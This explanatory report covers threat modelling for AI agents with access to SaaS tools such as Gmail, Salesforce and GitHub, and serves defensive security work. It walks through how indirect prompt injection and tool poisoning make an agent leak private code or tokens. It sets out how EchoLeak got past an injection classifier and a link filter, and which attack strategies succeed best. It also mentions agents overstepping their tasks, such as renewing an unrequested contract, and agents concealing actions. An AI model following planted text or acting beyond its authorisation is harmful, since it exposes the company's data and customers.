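# Threat modelling for AI agents with access to SaaS applications

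## What is a threat model, and what is an agent with SaaS access?

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system's security, how it could happen and what would limit the harm. Designers write one to fix flaws in a design before an attacker finds them. The method comes from software engineering, and companies now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Many of these tools connect to SaaS (software as a service) applications such as Gmail, Slack or Salesforce, which a vendor runs and customers use over the internet. An agent with access to these applications can search a company's mail, change its customer records and write to people outside the company. Anyone who manages to steer the agent can do some of these things too.

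### The four working questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Shostack (2024) argues in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that these questions organise most modern work in the field.

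The team first describes the system, usually in a diagram, and uses that description to list threats. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls for each entry to identify the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences for the people and assets affected. Microsoft does not consider the model complete until the team has chosen a remedy for each threat and added it to the system that tracks its other work.

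The hardest thing to establish about a threat model is whether it is good enough. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, says there is no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality, and that designers can seldom prove a design secure. A team can still test the design. For agents, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, following their effect as far as the system they would damage, and confirming that some control outside the AI model limited the outcome.

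### A support agent and one of its tasks

Unlike conventional software, an agent may take steps that its developers did not plan. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may try to renew the subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its payment limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. Conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover renewal, and an employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked. A threat model for an agent therefore has to cover the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks on it.

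For example, a support agent at a fictional software company answers customers' questions. To do this, it needs the customers' email and records, the staff's internal discussions and the code, so it has access to four providers. A provider is any SaaS service that the agent connects to, and the model provider is the company that runs the language model.

| Provider | Private data it holds | Can outsiders put text into it? | Can the agent send anything outside the company through it? |
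|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Correspondence with customers | Yes, by writing to the support address | Yes, by sending mail |
| Slack | Internal conversations | No | No |
| Salesforce | Customer records and support cases | Yes, through the text of a case | No |
| GitHub | Code in private repositories | Yes, through issues on public repositories | Yes, by commenting in public |

Suppose a support employee asks the agent to check whether a fault a customer reported by email is a known bug, and to reply to the customer.

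1. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context and tools, adds the request to the context window. The context window is all the text the model has before it at one time, and it already holds the company's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model processes the whole window and produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (here the mail search) and supplies its arguments (here the customer's name).
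3. The harness passes the call to the Gmail connector, the integration through which the agent reads from or acts in that provider.
4. The connector attaches a credential and sends the request to Gmail.
5. Gmail checks that the credential is valid and covers reading mail, then returns the matching messages.
6. The harness adds the messages to the context window, and the model works out its next step from the longer text.

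In later rounds of the loop, the agent searches the GitHub issues, looks up the customer's contract in Salesforce and finally calls the tool that sends mail. Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that such a loop leaves the agent open to planted instructions when it takes in outside data, because the text one tool returns helps determine which tool the model calls next.

The model never contacts Gmail and doesn't need the credential. OpenAI advises companies to keep credentials out of the context window. But if the company runs the harness on its own machines and rents the model, the text of the customer's mail may go to the model provider with every round of the loop. In the last stage, the application renders the model's output for a person to view. Google treats this stage as a security boundary too, because displaying an image link in the output can send data to an outside server.

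### How consent becomes a token

The credential the connector attaches is usually an OAuth token. OAuth is the standard for giving one application limited access to a user's account in another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice OAuth replaced, in which users gave an outside application their password. The application had to store the password and could reach far more of the account than it needed. To shut out one application, a user had to change the password, which shut out all the others as well.

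Google's developer documentation describes how a company connects an agent to Gmail with OAuth. The agent's application sends an employee's browser to a Google page, where the employee logs in, so the application never receives the password. The page lists the permissions the application requests, called scopes, such as reading or sending mail. If the employee agrees, Google's authorisation server returns a code, which the application exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.

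The application sends an access token with every request to Gmail. The token has a limited lifetime and works only for the scopes it was granted, so a token for Google Calendar cannot be used to access the user's contacts. When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, never to Gmail, and receives a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones.

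The employee consents once, and the agent can then work for a long time without anyone consenting again. Scopes are also coarse. A token that lets the agent reply to a customer also lets it email a stranger, and the token doesn't record which the employee intended. OpenAI similarly distinguishes access to a system from authority for everything an agent might do there. Some agents run without a consent screen. They use what Google calls a service account, which belongs to the application rather than a person, and the application uses a private key to obtain tokens for it.

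### What an MCP server supplies

A company could write its own connector for each provider. Alternatively, it could use MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for these connections that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user works in, the client is the component inside the host that talks to a server, and the server is an external program that gives access to a service. Each client connects to exactly one server, according to the Model Context Protocol architecture documentation. A server may run on the user's machine or elsewhere, and it can offer tools for the model to call, resources for it to read and ready-made prompts.

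When the client requests the list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The client places all of this in the context window because the model needs information about what a tool does to select one. Huang and colleagues point out that the model consequently processes the description as a natural-language instruction. Whoever writes the server therefore writes part of the text that steers the agent, and that person may work for neither the company nor the provider.

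The standard is heavily used. In July 2026 the project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. The version it released that month removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. The tool's name now goes in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can refuse a tool by name without opening the request body. This helps against tools the company never approved, but it helps less with the support agent's mail tool, which the company did approve, because a gateway that checks only the tool's name cannot tell a proper reply from a leak.

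### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows these parts using four elements, and Hernan and colleagues give the usual symbols for them. A circle is a process, or a program that does something with data. Two parallel lines are a data store, such as a file or database. A rectangle is an outside party, such as a person or another company's service. A one-way arrow is a data flow. Threat modellers add a dotted line to mark a trust boundary wherever data or requests pass between parts that they trust to different degrees.

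In the support agent's diagram, the harness and the connectors are processes. The company's token storage and the log of past conversations are data stores. Staff, customers, the four providers and the model provider are outside parties. Nearly every arrow in the agent's loop crosses a trust boundary, and Microsoft warns that data crossing one may need to be validated or blocked.

Diagrams of real systems grow quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a small firm's system that reads customers' e-mails and produces market reports. It has 27 data flows, seven data stores and ten processes, three of which contain a language model.

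Hernan and colleagues have a rule that matters especially for agents. Data does not come out of thin air, so the diagram must show who writes to each store and who reads from it. In the support agent's case, a customer types the text of the case, so the arrow from Salesforce to the company's own harness carries a stranger's words into the context window. If the diagram leaves out the customer, that arrow looks harmless, because Salesforce is a business application the company pays for and trusts.

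### STRIDE

Once the diagram is finished, the team checks each element for threats. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft and named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Each breaks one property a secure system should have.

| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example with the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | An outsider writes in a customer's name, and the agent replies with that customer's account details |
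| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Text in a Salesforce case leads the agent to alter another customer's record |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | Non-repudiation | An employee has the agent change a contract and denies it later, and the log shows only the agent's account |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality | The agent pastes code from a private repository into a public GitHub comment |
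| Denial of service | Overloading or crashing a system | Availability | A flood of long e-mails uses up the agent's quota, and real customers get no answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation | A customer with no Salesforce login gets the agent to fetch records that only staff may read |

Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six categories. They check data flows and data stores only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties only for spoofing and repudiation. The harness is a process, so all six categories apply to it.

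Microsoft recommends the checklist to beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole category, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker would reveal. Hernan and colleagues add that parts that are safe individually may not be safe together. This matters for agents because they constantly combine parts. Reading a private repository and commenting on a public issue are both ordinary tasks for the support agent, but an agent that can do both could copy the company's private code into a public comment.

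Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider STRIDE insufficient for the risks specific to generative AI, and an attempt to apply it to MCP suggests one reason. Huang and colleagues identified 57 threats across five components of an MCP system, with most classed as tampering or information disclosure and only one as repudiation. They classed prompt injection, the use of planted text to override an agent's instructions, as tampering. That is defensible, but a single planted e-mail could produce any of the six outcomes in the table. STRIDE sorts threats by the property that fails. Defenders also need to know how an attack reaches the agent, so threat models for agents name their attack classes separately.

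### One channel, and someone else's authority

Two properties of agents change the analysis more than any new category would. The first is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers learned to send the command and the data separately, so that the database can't run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix exists for current language models, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, the model may well comply.

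The company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the customer's e-mail and the GitHub issue all reach the support agent's model in this way. Google asks designers to separate instructions from other input, often with special control tokens, and says that an agent must distinguish the two reliably. David C sees such marking, and training models to favour instructions over data, as imposing a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but they do not justify drawing a trust boundary inside the context window, so it is prudent to treat every text the agent reads as a possible instruction.

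The other property concerns authority, and it is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler used its own right on the user's behalf.

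A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler, which had authority from both the user and the company and could not keep the two apart. Similarly, the support agent reads a customer's request and acts on it with tokens that an employee approved. When Gmail or Salesforce receives a valid token, it cannot tell whose request the call serves.

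Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so users could pass the compiler only files they already had the right to change. David C doubts that anything comparable will fix the problem in a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable", and favours limits on what the surrounding system can do. One such limit, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The rule is sound but restrictive. A customer has no access to the company's Salesforce records, so the support agent would lose access to them when it opened the customer's mail, and could not look up the contract it needs for the reply.

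A company that relaxes the rule has to plan for the worst case David C describes, which is the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the support agent, a stranger with an e-mail address could reach private data at four providers and extract it in two ways. The agent's effective blast radius is the part of this harm that the company's enforced controls don't prevent.

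## How do threat models name and separate the attacks?

Several organisations publish lists of attacks on agents that threat modellers can use. The lists differ in which attacks they name and where they separate one attack from another.

There is more agreement about the threats themselves. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public what threatens agents, how companies assess and reduce those threats, and what the government could do to help. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5), published in May, reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that concern about them is a barrier to adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic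 principles and practices of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, so they are evidence of a common view among practitioners but don't measure how serious the threats are.

### Four lists with different purposes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an example incident for most of the entries.

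| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended scope, for instance with leaked credentials | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker compromises a component that the agent loads, such as a tool | GitHub MCP exploit |
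| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's behaviour long after it arrives | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each | None |
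| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues aims of its own and may conceal what it does | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and his co-authors say early adopters have experienced all ten risks. They name an incident for only six, so the case for the other four rests more on expert judgement.

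OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers any application built on a large language model, including chatbots without tools. OWASP published a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. The other five risks, in order, are unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Vectors and embeddings are numerical forms of text that many applications use to find relevant documents.

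A community vote made up 75 percent of this list's ranking and data on real incidents 25 percent, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, so a high place does not mean that an attack is common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first although OWASP had relatively few recorded incidents of it. This could mean that attacks are rare or that companies rarely notice them. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that excessive agency is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

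*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is an unranked catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics, which are aims an attacker may have at some stage, such as Initial Access, Credential Access or Exfiltration (getting data out). Techniques are the methods of reaching these aims, and each has a number and a maturity label of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized.

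ATLAS also gives some idea of how much of this is new. It links many techniques to their counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Using a stolen application token has such a link, but prompt injection does not, and neither does getting an agent to search a company's mail and documents for passwords. This fits the view that Riggs and colleagues report. A security team will already have a procedure for a stolen token, but it may have none for an agent that finds the token and hands it over.

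OpenAI wrote its eight classes for security teams preparing to test an agent, and paired each class with something to confirm. For prompt injection, the team confirms that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action. For identity and delegation abuse, it confirms that authentication, scopes and credential revocation work as intended. OpenAI calls the classes "illustrative, not a formal mapping".

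Six of OpenAI's classes correspond closely to entries on OWASP's agentic list: prompt injection, tool misuse and excessive agency, identity and delegation abuse, supply-chain compromise, context and memory poisoning, and runaway or cascading execution. Sensitive-data disclosure corresponds to an entry on OWASP's LLM list. Control and audit tampering (weakening the safeguards or the evidence) has no entry of its own on either list, so a team that relies on them could forget to check whether the agent can alter its own log. OpenAI has no separate class for code execution, forged messages between agents, or misleading a human approver.

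### Five attacks in four vocabularies

For an agent with access to SaaS applications, five names cover much of the ground:

- **Direct prompt injection:** the person addressing the agent supplies text meant to override its instructions.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** the hostile instructions sit in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.
- **Tool poisoning:** an attacker places an indirect prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata.
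- **Credential theft:** someone takes a token, key or password that the agent or its vendor holds.
- **Insider risk:** a person or an agent may do harm with access that the company legitimately gave them.

None of the four vocabularies has exactly these five entries. The table gives the closest match in each.

| Attack | OWASP agentic list | OWASP LLM list | ATLAS | OpenAI's classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
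| Direct prompt injection | No separate name; closest is Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt injection, shared with indirect | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Prompt injection, shared with indirect |
| Indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack; Memory & Context Poisoning if the effect lasts | Prompt injection, shared with direct | Split: LLM Prompt Injection has Indirect and Triggered forms, and other techniques cover planting the text | Prompt injection; context and memory poisoning if the effect lasts |
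| Tool poisoning | No separate name; closest is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | No separate name; supply chain risks or prompt injection | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | No separate name; closest is supply-chain compromise |
| Credential theft | Identity & Privilege Abuse, which is wider | No separate name; closest is sensitive information disclosure | Split: several techniques for stealing credentials, others for using them | Identity and delegation abuse, which is wider |
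| Insider risk | Rogue Agents for an agent; no name for a person | Excessive agency for an agent; no name for a person | No obvious entry; closest is Data from AI Services | Tool misuse and excessive agency for an agent; no name for a person |

Putting direct and indirect injection in one class hides the fact that the company has more control over direct injection. It can decide who may talk to the support agent and discipline an employee who tries to override the agent's instructions, but it can't choose who writes to the support address. OpenAI's test, that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action, works well for the email but doesn't settle what a logged-in employee may ask for.

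ATLAS separates the two and adds a triggered form, in which an event in the company's own systems sets off the injection. The support agent normally opens the customer's mail after an employee asks for help. If the company had the agent answer every incoming email automatically, the attacker's message would start the agent, and no employee would be watching.

Only ATLAS lists tool poisoning under that name, and the term there covers more than hostile tool descriptions. MITRE also includes hostile text in a tool's responses and hidden behaviour in its code. In one of its examples, a poisoned email tool sends the message the user wanted but secretly blind-copies the attacker. The model reads nothing hostile, so the attack is not prompt injection, and a reviewer who checks only tool descriptions will miss it. MITRE excludes cases where a tool works as intended but fetches a hostile document.

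The definition has also broadened. An earlier wording, which MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* preserves, described the compromise of benign tools already in the agent's environment. The July 2026 text also covers tools that were malicious when first published. A company that sorted its threats by the earlier wording may have put some poisoned tools under another heading.

The two broad classes group credential theft with a design fault. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines Identity and Privilege Abuse as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. An agent with too many scopes therefore belongs in the same entry as an agent whose token a thief has copied, although a company fixes the first by narrowing the scopes and the second by revoking the token. ATLAS is more exact. It separates credentials by whether the attacker finds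 them in the agent's configuration, in documents indexed for the model to search, or in the mail, chat and code that the agent's tools can reach.

The largest gap is misuse by employees. For example, a support employee who is curious about a celebrity customer could ask the agent for everything it can find, without overriding any instructions or stealing a credential. MITRE's Data from AI Services comes closest to covering this, because it includes attackers who use an agent to collect data that a regular user couldn't access directly. But it describes an adversary who already has some access to the company's AI services, and it doesn't distinguish an employee from an intruder.

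Mapping one list to another does not fill such gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. This makes it easy for a company to find controls for a risk it has already named, but the crosswalk has no entry for a threat that is missing from all four lists.

### Ways in, results and actors

The five names also overlap, because they describe different features of an attack. Direct injection, indirect injection and tool poisoning describe how an attack reaches the agent. In the narrow sense of a hostile tool description, tool poisoning is a subtype of indirect injection, since the model reads the description as part of its context and the attacker never addresses the agent. It still deserves its own entry in a threat model, because the developer of an MCP server writes the tool descriptions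 and the company can review them before connecting the server, whereas the support agent's incoming mail comes from strangers.

Credential theft can start an attack or result from one. An attacker might steal the support agent's Gmail token from its vendor and read the mail without interacting with the agent. Or the attacker might use an injection to make the agent reveal a password. A stolen credential can also enable an injection. MITRE notes that an attacker who has a user's API key for a language model, a credential for calling the model from other software, can inject prompts directly into that user's conversations.

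The insider risk category specifies who acts but not how. An employee who types instructions meant to override the support agent's rules falls under both insider risk and direct injection, so a company that counts its threats under these five headings will count some of them twice. It may also assume that its control against injection deals with insiders, although the curious employee in the earlier example needed no injection.

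### One incident with several labels

Overlap is harder to avoid once an attack has several steps. Suppose an outsider sends the support address a message with hidden instructions. The agent follows them, finds a Salesforce token that a developer left in a private repository, and posts it in a public GitHub comment. The outsider copies the token and downloads customer records.

| Step | ATLAS | OWASP agentic list | OWASP LLM list | OpenAI's classes |
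|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider plants instructions in an email, and the agent follows them | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| The agent searches private code and finds the token | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Tool Misuse | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and excessive agency |
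| The agent posts the token in public | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tool Misuse | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive-data disclosure |
| The outsider uses the token at Salesforce | Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token | Identity & Privilege Abuse | No clear entry | Identity and delegation abuse |

Every label in the table is reasonable for its step, but a team that works from a single label for the whole incident can miss necessary fixes. If it records the incident as a prompt injection, it may add a filter for incoming mail and leave the Salesforce token valid. A team that records a credential theft may revoke the token but leave the agent free to post the next secret it finds.

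### A threat entry with six fields

A team can avoid this by describing each threat in separate fields and treating the published names as optional labels. OpenAI says a useful threat model connects the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise. Six fields are enough to record the path from an input to the harm. The right-hand column describes a simpler attack on the support agent, in which private code leaks.

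| Field | What the team records | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what starts the harmful sequence: an outsider, an employee, a supplier or the agent itself | A stranger with an email address and no account at the company |
| Entry point | Where the actor's input reaches the system | A message to the support address, which the Gmail connector fetches |
| Mechanism | How the input leads to the harmful action | Indirect prompt injection: the model follows instructions in the message |
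| Authority used | Whose permission makes the action possible, and through which credential | The agent's GitHub token, with which it can read private repositories and comment on public issues |
| Effect | What leaks, changes or stops, and whether staff can undo it | Private code appears in a public comment, and others may copy it before staff delete it |
| Affected provider | Where the harm falls | GitHub |

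The attack enters through Gmail and causes damage in GitHub. A team that reviewed the two connectors separately could miss this link, but recording the entry point and the affected provider in separate fields makes it visible.

Changing one or two fields produces a different threat with the same effect. If the entry point is a tool description from an MCP server, the threat is tool poisoning. If the actor is an employee and the mechanism is an ordinary request, the threat is insider risk. If a thief uses the GitHub token from another computer, the authority is the same but the agent plays no part, so no instruction to the agent and no check in the harness can stop the thief. The company would have to rely on GitHub to refuse the token or on its own staff to revoke it.

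The format also covers mistakes, which need no attacker. When the invoice agent tries to renew a subscription, the actor is the agent, and the mechanism is its own inference that the renewal would help with its task.

Each field should hold one value. If the same instructions could arrive by email or in a GitHub issue, the team writes two entries, because a control that closes one route may leave the other open. A longer attack also needs more than one entry. In the Salesforce case, the first entry lists the token's disclosure as its effect, and the second starts with an outsider who uses the stolen token to get in. This lets the team see that each entry needs its own control.

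When a team adds published labels, it should record the name, number and edition. The number alone is ambiguous because rankings change between editions. Excessive agency was sixth on the previous LLM list and is now third, while unbounded consumption is now sixth. Cross-references can also be wrong. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, the entry on using stolen session cookies links to T0103 (Deploy AI Agent) for the theft, but the technique for stealing the cookies is T0113.

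## How does injected text take over an agent?

Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in which of the model's inputs the attacker controls. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang et al., 2026) represents the agent's choice as a function, simplified here to T = A(S, U, H, C), where T is the next tool call, S the company's standing instructions, U the user's request, H the history of earlier tool calls, and C the content the agent has fetched from outside. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and writes a hostile U. In an indirect injection, the user makes an honest request and the attacker controls part of C. The attacker does not change the model, the standing instructions or the tools in either case.

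*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form, showing that an attacker could steer an application through the web pages and emails it retrieved, without prompting it directly.

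*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss injection as something that only embarrasses the model provider, when it puts their own company's data at risk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the two as overlapping, because an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model.

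### From a message to an action

An outsider could attack the fictional company's support agent as follows:

1. A stranger emails the support address about a login fault. The message also contains a passage written for the agent, which asks for private code in the reply.
2. An employee asks the agent to answer the new messages. The Gmail connector fetches them, and the harness adds them to the context window.
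3. The model works out its next step from the whole window. If the injection succeeds, the model produces a call that searches a private repository.
4. The harness runs the call with the agent's GitHub token. GitHub receives a valid token and returns the code.
5. The model calls the mail tool, with the stranger as the recipient and the code in the body.
6. The agent reports to the employee that it has answered the customer.

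The attack is only text until the fourth step, when the harness carries out the model's output with real credentials. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The fifth step is hard to spot because replying to customers is the agent's job. The sixth leaves the employee with no reason to look further. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and that its tool-call log is usually too long and complex for a person to check.

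Injected text can reach an agent through more than email. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* lists where outsiders' text enters common connectors and what an agent can do through each.

| Type of connector | Where outsiders' text enters | Actions an injection could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages, subject lines and attachments from any sender | Send, forward, archive or delete mail |
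| Calendar | Titles, descriptions and locations in invitations | Cancel events or accept invitations |
| Documents | Files shared from outside and comments by outside collaborators | Change many documents at once or create sharing links |
| Chat | Channels shared with other companies, uploaded files and messages from other apps | Post, edit or delete messages |
| Code | Issues, comments and README files from outside contributors | Delete files or merge code changes |
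| Tickets | Requests and comments from a customer portal | Edit a ticket or change its status |
| Customer records | Web forms, emails that become cases, and survey answers | Create or update records |

The threat model for the support agent assumes that outsiders can't put text into the company's Slack. That is true at present, but as the row for chat indicates, it will change when somebody opens a shared channel with a customer. The threat model needs a new entry on that day, even though nobody has changed the agent.

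### Why the model follows the text

Text injected by an outsider reaches the model through the same channel as the company's own instructions. According to Willison, models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. Models' output also varies from run to run, so a model may ignore a passage one time and follow it the next.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which people attacked agents, and sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which worked in 4.3 percent of attempts, was to insert fake reasoning steps, as if the model had already thought the matter through. The researchers also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that imitated the markers between parts of a conversation, or faked messages from the user and the assistant, were among the three strategies that transferred best, at around 30 percent.

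These attacks copy the form of text that a model normally has reason to act on. This suggests that a passage's form, which any outsider can imitate, affects how much authority a model gives it. The ranking of strategies is weak evidence, because some participants repeatedly used a favourite strategy and the leading strategies had similar success rates.

Agents sometimes fail to recognise an injection, and they can also follow one that they are able to recognise. Ying and colleagues found that agents could often identify an injection when explicitly asked to, but still followed malicious instructions while using tools.

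### The lethal trifecta and EchoLeak

Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make an agent collect private data and send it out. The support agent has all three capabilities. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three, because no vendor can check every combination of tools its customers assemble.

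EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows how the three can occur together in one SaaS product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed that an outsider could extract this data by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because it read like ordinary instructions to a person and did not mention AI. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the documents into the address of an image. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then loaded the image automatically and sent the data in the request.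 A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done, but it is not a known case of theft.

Copilot didn't need a tool for sending data in this case, so a team that listed only the agent's tools would have found no way for data to leave. PromptArmor warns of a similar mistake with connectors that vendors describe as read-only. A web search sends its query to another company's server, so an attacker who controls that server can read whatever the model put into the query. Willison reports that vendors have fixed most attacks of this kind promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Models still tend to follow planted text, so the same kind of attack will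 work again when somebody finds another route.

### Harm without an exit

An outsider needs all three parts of the trifecta to steal private data by indirect injection, but an injection can cause other harm without all three. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A hostile marketing message leads the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. In another scenario, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a hidden weakness into the software instead.

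| What the company removes | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Theft of records through the agent | An injection makes the agent send fraudulent mail from the company's address |
| Untrusted content | Indirect injection | An employee misuses the agent, or the agent makes a mistake |
| Every way to send data out | Theft of data by an outsider | An injection makes the agent delete or corrupt records, or mislead the employee |

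Even if the company removed the support agent's mail tool and its permission to comment on GitHub, a Salesforce case containing injected instructions could still lead it to overwrite another customer's contract. A read-only agent can also do harm if an employee relies on its summary. To cause this kind of damage, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and produces output that a person or system acts on.

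The trifecta is still a useful quick test for data theft, and a company can apply it without measuring anything. But a team that used it as its whole threat model would approve agents that can destroy data, as long as they can't leak it.

### Attacks published in 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the user had really clicked. Another browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

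The security company Adversa AI also covers ChatGPT connectors and memory poisoning. *¿Está su asistente de IA de su lado?* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, also lists poisoned models. Adversa AI presents the lethal trifecta as the cause of all four attacks. This explanation doesn't fit the forged click well, because the attacker faked the user's request and needed no hostile text in the fetched content, so a filter that scanned incoming documents would not have helped.

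A single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents in a company's ChatGPT workspace, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

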